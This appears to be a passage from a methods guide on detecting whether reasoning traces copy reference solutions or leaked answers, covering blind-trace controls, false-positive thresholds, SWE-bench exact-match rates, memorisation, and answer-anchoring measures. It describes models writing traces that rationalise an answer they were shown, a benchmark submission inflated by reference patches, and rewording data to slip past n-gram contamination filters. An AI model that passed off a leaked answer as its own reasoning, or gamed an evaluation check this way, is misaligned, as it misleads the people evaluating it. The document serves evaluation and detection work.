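A reference coverage of 20% may be strong evidence of copying on one set of problems and ordinary on another. To interpret a score, a reviewer needs to compare it with scores on the same measure from cases where the model could not have copied. Three controls provide such scores, and each accounts for different innocent causes of overlap.

### Blind traces, mismatched references and problem text

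Blind traces come from the same model on the same problems with the same settings, but without the reference text in the prompt. Their overlap with the reference includes the model's usual phrasing, steps that any solution needs, quotations from the problem and text memorized in training. If traces score higher when the prompt includes the reference, its presence caused the extra overlap.

Even so, comparing the two prompts may not isolate copying, because any worked solution in a prompt, even an irrelevant one, might make a model write more like a textbook. To control for this, Qiu and Agarwal also ran the model with a solution to a different problem. They chose each substitute from the same subject, with a different answer and a length as close as possible to the real solution's, and used no substitute twice for the same model. The drawback is that this control requires another set of traces.

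Another control needs no new traces. It compares each existing trace with the solution to a different problem, so any remaining overlap must come from stock phrases and common notation. Shrestha and Tessier (2026) shuffled references this way in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, but to test whether self-distillation works because the teacher is given the right solution. In one comparison, the student scored 61.7% on the 2025 AIME when the teacher was given solutions to the wrong problems and 49.2% when it was given the right ones.

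Shrestha and Tessier's shuffle never leaves a solution with its own problem, and in their science dataset it stays within each subject. A copying check should do the same, because a geometry solution shares few stock phrases with a trace about prime numbers. It should also match the references for length and leave out near-duplicate problems, whose solutions may be almost the same. Shrestha and Tessier repeated their comparisons with three different pairings to check that the results did not depend on one shuffle. String matching takes so little compute that a program can compare each trace with 20 other solutions.

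The remaining control removes every n-gram that already occurs in the problem statement, so that quoting the question doesn't count as overlap. For unbroken matches, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, subtract the longest stretch a match shares with the prompt and keep the match only if at least 50 characters are left. If that stretch is 30 characters long, for example, the match must be at least 80 characters long to count.

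Here is a made-up example of how the controls work together.

| Comparison | Average coverage at n = 8 |
|---|---|
| Traces with the solution in view | 35% |
| The same traces, without the problem's n-grams | 28% |
| Blind traces, without the problem's n-grams | 8% |
| Blind traces against other problems' solutions | 1% |

Of the 28% coverage that remains after removing the problem's text, about 1 percentage point is stock phrasing, 7 points come from working on the same problem or remembering its solution, and 20 come from having the solution in view. This subtraction only works for averages. A single trace with 28% coverage could still be an unusual innocent one, so judging single traces requires a threshold.

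### Setting a threshold from blind traces

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in testing whether models have memorised their training data. The researchers gave OLMo 2 32B the start of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them word for word. For 10-token continuations, it reproduced about 7.5% of passages from its training data, but also about 1.8% of comparable passages outside that data. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore predictable text.

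Their method for choosing a threshold also works for copying. Sort the N blind scores from highest to lowest, choose an acceptable false-positive rate α, and calculate

$$K = \lfloor \alpha(N+1) \rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The threshold is the K-th highest blind score, and the rule flags only traces that score strictly above it. With 2,000 blind traces and α = 1%, K is 20, so the threshold is the 20th highest score, which is the 99th percentile.

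This works because a new innocent trace, produced in the same way as the blind ones, is equally likely to land at any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. Its chance of landing in the top K places is K/(N + 1), or less if some scores are tied. With fewer than 99 blind traces, K is 0 for a 1% false-positive rate, so no threshold can guarantee that rate.

Ninety-nine blind traces are a bare minimum. The 1% false-positive rate is an average over all the sets of blind traces that someone might have collected, and the rate for a particular small set can be much higher. With 99 traces, there is about a 5% chance that the true rate is above 3%. With 2,000, it will usually be between 0.6% and 1.5%.

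Repeated attempts at one problem are less informative for setting a threshold than the same number of attempts at different problems. Song and colleagues found that attempts by one model on the same problems share most of their short n-grams, and all the attempts at a problem are also compared with the same reference. Sixteen blind traces for each of 125 problems make 2,000 traces, but these may be little more informative than one trace per problem. Covering more problems with fewer attempts at each is better.

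A threshold of this kind can also make use of short matches. If a trace shares ten separate 8-word runs with a solution, and no blind trace shares more than two, the total is good evidence of copying even though each run could be a coincidence. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) argues that five-word matches are too easily coincidental to prove memorisation, and that adding up matches which prove nothing individually doesn't produce a valid total. That is right about totals that have no baseline, but here the blind traces provide one.

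### How many flags are right?

When few traces are copies, a large share of flags can be wrong even at a 1% false-positive rate. Suppose 2% of 10,000 traces are copies, and the threshold catches 80% of them. It then flags 160 of the 200 copies and 98 of the 9,800 innocent traces, so only 62% of the 258 flags are right.

In general, if π is the share of traces that are copies (the base rate) and s is the share of copies caught, the share of flags that are right is

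$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

The next table shows how much this depends on the base rate. The last column is for a stricter threshold, which is assumed to catch only 60% of copies. A false-positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 blind traces.

| Share of traces that are copies | Flags that are right (α = 1%, s = 80%) | Flags that are right (α = 0.1%, s = 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7% | 38% |
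| 0.5% | 29% | 75% |
| 2% | 62% | 92% |
| 10% | 90% | 99% |
| 30% | 97% | 99.6% |

If copying is rare, most flags at the 1% threshold are wrong, so the stricter threshold is better even though it misses more copies. If nearly a third of traces are copies, the 1% threshold is better because it finds more of them and hardly any of its flags are wrong.

The base rate is usually unknown and varies between datasets. In Qiu and Agarwal's study, among the answers that the solution corrected, close reproduction was more than three times as common on the hardest MATH problems as on OpenThoughts. The rates across all traces could be quite different.

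Estimating a lower limit on the share of correct flags doesn't require knowing the base rate. In the example above, the threshold flagged 258 of 10,000 traces. Even if every trace were innocent, it should flag only about 100 by mistake, so at least 158 of the 258 flags (61%) should be right. If it had flagged only about 100, there would be no evidence of copying. This limit is approximate because the number of mistakes varies by chance.

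Cooper and colleagues stress that their guarantee applies to one test at a time. If copying were rare in a dataset the size of Tang and colleagues', which has 285,500 traces, a 1% threshold would flag more than 2,800 traces that contain no copying.

### Why one threshold will not suit every problem

A threshold calculated from a whole dataset can be wrong for every part of it. Suppose half the references are 30 words long and the other half are 300. A ten-word stock phrase contains 13% of the 8-grams in a 30-word reference but only 1% of those in a 300-word one, so nearly all the highest blind scores will belong to the short references. A threshold that flags 1% of innocent traces overall might then flag 2% of those with short references and none of those with long ones. That threshold is too low for the short references and so high for the long ones that it misses copies.

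It makes sense to group references by length (for example, under 50 words, 50 to 150, and over 150) and set a threshold for each group using at least a few hundred blind problems. Each dataset also needs its own thresholds, as each benchmark did in Singh and colleagues' study, because notation and stock phrases differ between datasets.

The blind traces should also resemble the traces under test, which is difficult because withholding the solution can change their length. In Qiu and Agarwal's experiment on hard problems, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 17,900 tokens in thinking mode without the solution and 11,033 with it. A longer trace has more chances to match by accident, so blind traces like these would make the threshold slightly too high.

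Accuracy has the opposite effect. A model that fails a problem may never reach the last steps of the solution, so its trace overlaps less with the reference than a correct one. In that experiment, nearly all the blind attempts failed, so a threshold set from them could flag a trace merely for being correct. Where possible, evaluators should compare correct traces with correct blind traces. This control isn't available for problems the model never solves without the reference, so flags on those problems deserve less confidence.

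### Short references can match by chance

SWE-bench is a benchmark in which models fix real software bugs. Each task has a reference patch, the change a human programmer made. In November 2025, SWE-bench published an analysis of how many submitted patches matched the reference exactly, which shows how often a short reference is reproduced verbatim without anyone suspecting cheating.

Patches contain other information besides the code, so the program cannot compare the files directly. It first removes comments, ignores files that the reference patch did not change, and splits both patches into hunks, the blocks of neighbouring lines that a patch changes. A submission counts as a match if it contains every hunk of the reference patch verbatim.

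| Version of the benchmark | Average share of exact matches | Range across submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 6.7% (about 34 of 500) | 0% to 13% |
| Lite | 4% (12 of 300) | 0% to 11.2% |
| Full | 2.45% (about 56 of 2,294) | 0% to 4.05% |

These averages leave out one submission, Honeycomb, which matched the reference on 78.7% of tasks in Verified and 87.2% in Lite. Its developers had uploaded 2,236 patches to Verified instead of 500, apparently by mistake, and the extra ones seem to have included reference patches. Among the 500 patches that counted, only 16 (3.2%) matched.

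Many of the ordinary matches are probably unavoidable. According to Epoch AI, a research group, an experienced engineer could finish 39% of the tasks in Verified within 15 minutes, and the reference patches for those tasks change only 5 lines on average. There may be only one natural way to write such a fix. A hunk also usually includes a few unchanged lines on either side of each change, and every patch to the same place will share them. A match of 11 lines may therefore contain only 5 that the model wrote and 6 from the existing code.

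One exact match is therefore weak evidence of copying here, but a high overall rate of exact matches in a submission can be strong evidence. SWE-bench plans to question any submission with a rate above 20%, well above the highest ordinary rate of 13%. This threshold is based on other submissions, much as a copying threshold is based on blind traces, although nobody can be sure that all of those submissions were free of copying.

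The same approach works for short hints. Suppose 30 of 200 traces contain their hint word for word, compared with 10 of 200 blind traces. Then about 20 of the 30 matches are probably due to the hint being in the prompt, but the counts don't show which 20. If a hint appears in a fifth of the blind traces for its problem, finding it in another trace is weak evidence of copying.

### Blind traces can recall the solution

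Exact matches can also come from memorization. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models for up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. All three reproduced parts of reference patches. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact line numbers of a change when given little more than the task's identifier.

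Recalled details can also appear in a reasoning trace. One task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement did not explicitly ask for. The parameter appeared in GPT-5.2's trace anyway, described as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", referring to software versions. A reviewer who had seen the reference patch might well conclude that the model had access to it, but the patch was not in the prompt.

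If a model has memorised a solution, its blind traces will also have high coverage, so a trace that recalls the solution from memory won't be mistaken for a copy. But a copied trace won't stand out either. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that asks a model to repeat a passage. The model repeated familiar and unfamiliar passages equally often, so the comparison could not show what it had memorised.

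A few memorised solutions can also raise the threshold too far. If a model has memorised the solutions to 2% of the problems, their blind traces can fill the top 2% of scores, and the 99th percentile may be close to 100% coverage, which almost no copy of any other solution would exceed. To avoid this, evaluators can set aside the problems whose blind traces already reproduce the solution, list them as unscorable and recalculate the threshold from the rest.

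Problems published after the model's training data ended offer a cleaner test, because the model cannot have memorised their solutions, though it can still recall older text they contain. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested models on four books too new to be in their training data. The models reproduced boilerplate and a Bible verse quoted in one of the books, but nothing unique to any of them.

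### How much do models and people overlap with existing text?

Aerni and colleagues measured how much text chatbots share with the web when nobody is trying to make them copy. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 ordinary requests, such as writing a tutorial or a film review, and searched 10 terabytes of web text for matches of at least 50 characters.

For most models, between 8% and 15% of the output was part of such a match. Factual and explanatory writing overlapped at least three times as much as creative writing, and encyclopaedia articles averaged more than 27% overlap. Long matches were rare, with about 2.5% of outputs containing a 100-character match and about 0.01% containing a 1,000-character match.

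Memorization accounted for some of the overlap. When the models wrote about news events from before their training data ended, the overlap was almost twice as high as for later events. But many of the matches were stock phrases. One of the most predictable was the start of the harmonic series in LaTeX, `1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \cdots + \frac{1}{`, which is exactly 50 characters long. A single standard formula in a mathematical trace can therefore trigger a 50-character rule.

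The researchers also checked text that people posted online after the models' training data ended, and the median overlap was zero in all three kinds of writing they compared. A threshold based on solutions written by people would therefore probably be too low for reasoning models and could flag a model's ordinary phrasing as copying.

Film reviews were an exception to the low human averages, with a mean overlap above 7%, because some reviewers had plagiarised. Of 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap, 101 contained verbatim copies of older reviews on the same site and 21 were copies from other websites. A control group can thus include the copying it is supposed to exclude. Blind traces can also include copying if the model can search the web or a bug leaves the solution in some prompts. Someone should read the highest-scoring blind traces before using blind traces to set a threshold.

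Like the contamination rules, these percentages and the match lengths from memorisation research don't transfer directly to copying checks, which search far less text. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, found that sentences absent from a model's training data could still match that data for up to 49 tokens, so they counted only matches of 50 tokens or more. A copying check that has its own blind traces can usually set a much lower limit.

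### What to report for each flag

A flag should come with enough information for another reader to dispute it. The invented example below uses a 150-word reference that shares no 8-gram with its problem statement.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Matched span | 31 consecutive words, shown as they appear in both original texts |
| Position | Words 212 to 242 of a 6,400-word trace |
| Score | 17% coverage (24 of 143 word 8-grams), after light normalisation |
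| Mismatched references | At most 1% against 20 other solutions |
| Blind traces, same problem | 40 traces, median 0%, highest 6% |
| Blind traces, references of similar length | 600 traces from 600 problems, 99th percentile 9%, two scores of 17% or more |

A reviewer can read the matched span to judge the match directly, and its position may suggest why the match occurred. A match in the opening lines may be a restatement of the question, while one after pages of failed attempts may mean that the model stopped working on the problem and used the solution. The point where the answer first appears in the trace is also worth recording, because it may be a sign of rationalising.

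The last row shows how unusual the score is. If b of the N blind traces score at least as high as the flagged one, the p-value in Cooper and colleagues' test is (b + 1)/(N + 1), which here is 3/601, or 0.5%. This is the chance that an innocent trace would score at least this high. The chance that this trace is innocent is a different quantity, because it also depends on how common copying is in the dataset.

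## What copying leaves no shared run of text?

A flag like this one depends on a run of shared words. But a model can take its steps, or just its answer, from the reference text and leave no run longer than a few tokens. Trace B, the paraphrased copy in the counting problem, is one example. Here are three more invented traces for the same problem:

> Translated copy: Schreibe n = 7k + 3 mit k ≥ 0. Wegen n ≤ 1000 gilt 7k ≤ 997, also k ≤ 142, und es gibt 143 solche Zahlen.
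>
> Reordered copy: There are 143 such integers: if n ≤ 1000 and n = 7k + 3 with k ≥ 0, then 7k ≤ 997, so k ≤ 142.
>
> Trace D: It must be 143. The numbers are 3, 10, 17, ..., 997. Counting them gives (997 − 3)/7 + 1 = 143.

The first two use every step of the reference. Trace D is trace C, the innocent solution, with one extra sentence at the start. Suppose the model that wrote trace D had the number 143 in its prompt but no worked solution.

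The table gives the scores after light normalisation. The last column is the share of the reference's 29 tokens in the longest common subsequence.

| Kind of copying | Longest run | 5-gram coverage | 8-gram coverage | Longest common subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase (trace B) | 2 | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Translation | 5 | 4% | 0% | 62% |
| Renamed variable (trace A with j for k) | 8 | 32% | 9% | 86% |
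| Reordered steps | 9 | 36% | 9% | 55% |
| Answer only (trace D) | 1 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Coverage at n = 8 never exceeds 9%, so it misses all five cases. The subsequence scores look better, but only because these traces are as short as the reference, and the same scores would be weak evidence of copying in a long trace.

Renaming a variable breaks up the shared runs of text but leaves the remaining pieces in order. Replacing variable names with placeholders can restore the match, but routine algebra then matches too. Reordering the pieces lowers the subsequence score more than it lowers a count of short n-grams. If the model had moved whole 20-word sentences, 8-grams would still find them.

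Translation changes the prose but not the formulas. A program that compared only formulas would find all of the reference's formulas in the German copy, in the same order. It would also match two independent solutions that used the same notation, so it would need blind traces as a control.

Paraphrase is harder to detect. Trace B contains all four of the numbers that appear in the reference but not in the question, and trace C contains only two, so comparing numbers separates them. However, a model that used B's method without copying would write the same four numbers, so the comparison identifies only the method.

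### Reworded questions and benchmark filters

Paraphrase and translation were known problems for benchmark filters by 2023. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used a language model to reword test questions and trained Llama 2 13B on the reworded versions. Its score rose from 54.8 to 85.9 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and from 28.7 to 95.3 on the school word problems in GSM8K.

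They then tested several detectors on sets of 200 pairs. Half the pairs in each set matched a question with its reworded version, and the other half were random. A 10-gram filter had an F-measure of 0 on every reworded or translated set.

The method partly guaranteed that zero, because their program kept rewording a question until an overlap check no longer flagged it. They also changed the format of large numbers and swapped abbreviations for full terms, and normalisation could undo some of these changes. The result is good evidence that evading an n-gram filter takes little effort, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary paraphrase would evade one.

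Embedding search, which compares meanings, did better but was unreliable. One embedding model scored between 0.81 and 0.99 on reworded English questions but at most 0.18 on Chinese translations. A multilingual model handled the translations but scored 0.11 on reworded history questions. No single similarity cut-off suited every subject. A cut-off of 0.8 worked for algebra but missed reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 would have flagged many unrelated algebra questions. When a language model checked each pair found by an embedding search, the combined method scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on the reworded and translated sets.

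Some of the pairs that this method found in real datasets were probably not copied. The test set of the MATH benchmark contains the question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" and its training set contains "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" The two questions share no run longer than two words. Two people could easily have written them independently, so a judge that finds the same meaning in both has not shown that either was copied.

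N-gram filters also fail because a model can reproduce a passage word for word after a filter has removed it from the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected 50-token passages that the models could finish verbatim from the first half. They then deleted those passages from the data and trained new models from scratch.

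Models trained on data with only exact copies of the passages removed still completed up to 40% of the passages. Removing every stretch of text that shared a 5-gram with a passage reduced the figure to about 1%. Near-duplicates accounted for many of the remaining completions, and others were predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. A copying check that uses blind traces therefore can't rely on a filtered training set to rule out recall.

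Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on deliberately damaged copies of recent texts. With about half the tokens replaced at random, no copy contained a long run of the original. A model with only half a billion parameters still learned to complete the original text verbatim, apparently by combining many copies in which different tokens had been replaced. An n-gram comparison between those training examples and the original would have found no match.

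### Measuring the answer's influence

If the words have changed, another option is to measure how much the answer influenced the model as it wrote the trace. Peng and colleagues propose three such measures for traces that a model writes towards a fixed answer. Q is the question, A is the answer in the prompt and T is the trace.

The first, lexical anchoring, is the word-overlap score. It covers the content words w that occur in A but not in Q:

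$$\text{lexical} = \frac{\sum_{w} \text{idf}(w)\,\min(\text{tf}_T(w), \text{tf}_A(w))}{\sum_{w} \text{idf}(w)\,\text{tf}_A(w)}$$

The term $\text{tf}_T(w)$ is the number of times w occurs in the trace, and $\text{idf}(w)$ gives rare words more weight. Computing them requires only the texts.

Trajectory anchoring needs the model's probabilities. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty about the next token: it is 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely, 1 bit when two are, and 0 when the model is certain. The measure compares the entropy with and without the answer in view, averaged over the m tokens of the trace:

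$$\text{trajectory} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, t_{<i})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, A, t_{<i})\big)\Big]$$

where $t_{<i}$ is the trace up to position i. If seeing the answer cuts the plausible next tokens from four to two, that position contributes 1 bit. The words of the trace need not resemble the answer at all.

Probabilistic anchoring works in the opposite direction and asks how much easier the trace makes it to predict the answer. Let $\ell(A \mid C)$ be the average log-probability, in base 2, of the answer's tokens in context C. Then

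$$\text{probabilistic} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\ell(A \mid Q, T) - \ell(A \mid Q)}{-\ell(A \mid Q)}\right)$$

where the clip sets negative values to 0. If the answer takes 2 bits per token to predict from the question alone and 1.5 bits after the trace, the score is 0.25.

To test the measures, they sampled 10,000 questions from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots. Qwen3-Max produced an answer to each question through several rounds of drafting, scoring and merging. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 then wrote traces leading to these answers under different prompts, and the main analysis used 5,000 traces per prompt.

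One prompt asked for reasoning that connected the question to the answer. A second also told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, and a third added threats to that instruction. The fourth method had the model outline its reasoning as a list of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", then write the trace from the outline. On the scales below, 0 is the average for blind traces and 50 is the median of the four methods.

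| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the answer, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly lowered the word overlap but increased the answer's influence on the generation. A detector that relied on overlap would have scored these traces as cleaner than the neutral ones. Peng and colleagues compare the effect to trying not to think of a white bear. They hypothesize that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid stating it, and they list tests of the model's internal activity that could check this.

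The rise is modest, with the unscaled entropy gap going from 0.315 to 0.347. With Qwen3-8B, the scaled trajectory score rose only from 49.6 to 50.8. An earlier version of the paper used an entropy measure that did not compare the model with and without the answer. On that measure, the increase under the basic instruction disappeared once the researchers corrected for blind traces.

For detection, the difference between blind traces and the rest matters more. Putting the answer in the prompt raised the average entropy gap about fourteenfold, from 0.023 in blind traces. It little more than doubled the lexical score, from 5.7% to a median of 12.8% across the four methods. Individual traces vary widely around these averages.

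A separate experiment tested such traces as training data. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507, wrote new traces with the same methods for 100,000 LMArena questions. Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% on the 2025 AIME before this training, 33.3% after training on the neutral traces, 35.0% after training on those with a hidden answer, and 40.0% after training on the outlined ones. Some of the loss was probably unrelated to copying, because the training questions included little competition mathematics.

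Both probability measures suit long answers better than short ones. A correct trace that has just derived 143 makes "143" almost certain, whether or not the model had the answer beforehand, so traces C and D would both have a probabilistic score close to 1. Calculating the score partway through the trace is more informative. Peng and colleagues did this at several points and found that, under the neutral prompt, about three-fifths of the total gain came in the second half.

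### When the leaked item is one number

The prompt often contains only a final answer, which in mathematics is usually a single number. No n-gram rule can detect copying of that answer, because trace D matches it no better than trace C does.

The leak can still do a lot of damage. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write traces under two prompts. One contained only the problem, and the other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that reached it. They kept only traces that ended with the correct answer, which left 935 problems with a trace from each prompt. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set of traces.

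The copy of the model trained on blind traces, which were written without seeing the answer, scored 95.1% on MATH-500, about the same as the untrained model. The copy trained on traces written with the answer in view scored 78.9%, which is 16.2 points lower. The gap was 27.2 points on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, but there was none on the easiest level of MATH-500. The traces written with the answer in view were shorter, but length does not explain the result, because a copy trained on blind traces cut to the same lengths scored 95.0%.

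Most of the loss came from the request to reach the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive it first, the loss fell to 4.3 points. With two more neutral instructions, it was 1.3 and 0.7 points.

What these traces have in common is that many state the answer near the start. Lee and colleagues measure this with the answer-first rate. For a collection of traces 𝒞, let pos(c) be the position at which trace c first mentions the correct answer, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Then

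$$\text{AFR}(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \mathbf{1}[\text{pos}(c) < 0.2]$$

By this definition, trace D is answer-first, because 143 appears about 12% of the way through. In trace C it first appears at 95%.

The answer-first rate was 47.4% for traces written with the answer in view and 26.6% for blind ones. That difference is very unlikely to be chance, but the measure is a poor test of a single trace. If a tenth of all traces had the answer in view, only about 17% of the answer-first traces would have had it in view. The rate is more useful for a whole dataset. If the same model wrote an unlabelled set on similar problems and 32% of those traces were answer-first, roughly a quarter of the set probably had the answer in view.

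A blind trace can mention the answer early because a small number such as 3 appears in the question or in an intermediate step, or because the model guesses correctly and then checks. Some problems also produce answer-first traces more often than others. When the trace written with the answer in view was answer-first, the blind trace for the same problem was also answer-first in 48.9% of cases, compared with 6.0% for the other problems.

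The rate also depends on the model. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showing the answer lowered the rate by 0.2 points, so the rate would have revealed nothing. Across eight models, larger rises in the rate were associated with larger losses after training (a correlation of 0.96).

Training can also pass on the answer-first habit. The copy of Qwen3-8B trained on traces written with the answer in view was answer-first in 48.7% of its MATH-500 attempts, compared with 36.5% for the copy trained on traces written without it. Neither copy had the answer in its prompt, so an early answer can come from a leak in the training data instead of the current prompt.

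Another experiment suggests that very little text may be involved. Lee and colleagues took the 438 answer-first traces from the set written with the answer in view and deleted the line that first stated the answer, typically about 1.4% of the trace. The model trained on the original traces scored 64.2%, and the one trained on the edited traces scored 88.8%. The deletion closed 83% of the gap to blind traces for the same problems. It also removed the evidence used to calculate the answer-first rate, even though the model had written the rest of the trace with the answer in view.

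By contrast, string matching works well when the model has a long text to copy, as in code tasks, where the "answer" is a whole reference program. Verbatim fragments of the program appeared in 92.1% of traces when the model had seen it and 12.2% when it had not.

### Finding where the answer appears

The answer-first rate depends on recognising the answer, which is harder in some tasks than others. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had to recognise answers in *Reasoning that Travels*, a study of whether one model can use another's reasoning. They cut each trace into ten parts, gave a second model progressively more of it, and recorded when the trace first revealed the correct answer.

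On AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the program searched for the answer as a standalone number. This takes little compute, but it can count an intermediate value as the answer, as with the 997 in trace C. It would also miss "one hundred and forty-three" unless the program converted number words to digits.

On the other two benchmarks, they used a language model to find the answer. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test whose answers are single letters, and the letter A occurs throughout English text. ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles solved by filling in a grid, so no single string is the answer.

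When the second model had to answer AIME problems immediately, 94.5% of its first correct answers came at or after the point where the trace revealed the answer, so it was mostly reading the answer from the trace. When it could continue the reasoning, 88.11% came before that point. Cheng and colleagues examined 494 early successes on problems the model had failed without help. The partial trace supplied a general approach in 235 of them and concrete intermediate results in 234. A model can therefore benefit from another model's method without seeing the answer, and a search for the answer would not detect this.

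A trace can also reveal much of a solution before it contains the whole. On ZebraLogic, 40.1% of the first correct forced answers came before the complete solution had appeared, but by the time of a first correct answer the trace had revealed 82.8% of the grid on average. A check for the complete solution would miss the leak in many of these cases.

### Hints in the model's own style

In some pipelines, another program rewords material from the reference and adds it to the trace. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) describes SPLICE, a method that repairs failed attempts at difficult mathematics problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking writes the trace, while a tutor model compares its progress with a human-written solution. If the attempt stalls, the tutor deletes everything after the last useful step and inserts a hint, and the first model continues from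 the hint.

The hints have five levels. The lowest names the next goal, and the highest carries out the step the model is stuck on. Before inserting a hint, the tutor rewrites it in the first model's style, partly to keep the finished trace in one voice and partly because the model tends to ignore text that doesn't read like its own. For the next 200 tokens, the program also blocks words such as "Wait" and "But", which the model might use to dismiss the hint.

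Of 2,130 finished traces, 1,362 contain at least one hint. String matching against the reference solution could easily miss these hints because the tutor deliberately used different wording. The solution was also never in the writing model's prompt, so checking the prompt would wrongly suggest that none of the trace came from the solution.

Token probabilities are more revealing. Hints made up only 3.5% to 4.6% of the training tokens, but before training, the student model assigned them one-sixth the probability of the surrounding text. A sudden run of improbable tokens could therefore mark an insertion, but it could also mark an original idea or an unusual name, so on its own it is only a reason to read the passage more closely.

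This signal does not carry over to the student's own traces. After training, the student wrote hint-like passages in 30.5% of its proof attempts without a tutor inserting them, and these passages were highly predictable to it. The most reliable evidence of insertion is the record that Mahdavi and colleagues keep of every hint and its location. Any pipeline that edits traces could store the same information with almost no extra effort.

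### What the alternatives cost

A language model can in principle judge all these kinds of copying, but its judgments need checking. Cheng and colleagues checked 50 of the labels describing what had helped the second model and agreed with 42. Peng and colleagues had two models rate how much 500 traces per method depended on the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the neutral traces an average of 3.56 and those with a hidden answer 3.59, while GPT-5.4 gave them 4.48 and 4.38. The two models disagreed about which group was worse, and their average ratings differed by almost a point, so a cut-off chosen for one would not work for the other.

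| Measure | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of rare single words | The two texts and word frequencies | Independent solutions by the same method; prompts that tell the model to avoid the words |
| Embedding search | An embedding model and a cut-off for each subject | Some translations; problems that share a template |
| Trajectory anchoring | Next-token probabilities with and without the reference | Models that don't expose probabilities; probably bare answers, which affect few tokens |
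| Probabilistic anchoring | The probability of the answer before and after the trace | Short answers, which any correct trace makes predictable |
| Answer-first rate | The correct answer and blind traces from the same model | Single traces; answers that are common numbers |
| Exact search for the answer | The correct answer in a recognisable form | Letters, answers in several parts, numbers written as words |
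| Model judge | At least one model call per trace, and people to check a sample | Disagreement between judges; two innocent texts with the same content |

Trajectory anchoring is the most direct of these measures for a paraphrase like trace B, but it is also among those that need the most computation. Peng and colleagues reduced the computation by measuring entropy at five points in each trace instead of at every token. An auditor who has the traces but cannot run the model that wrote them would have to use another model's probabilities, which may not show the same influence.

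Anyone who can rerun the original model can use a simpler test, which is to change the answer in the prompt. If the new prompt gives 144 and the new trace opens with "It must be 144", the number came from the prompt. Peng and colleagues swapped answers this way and measured how much the whole trace changed. Two traces written with the same answer would also differ, so the test needs several runs with each answer. It can show that a model uses answers in its prompt, but not where an existing trace came from.
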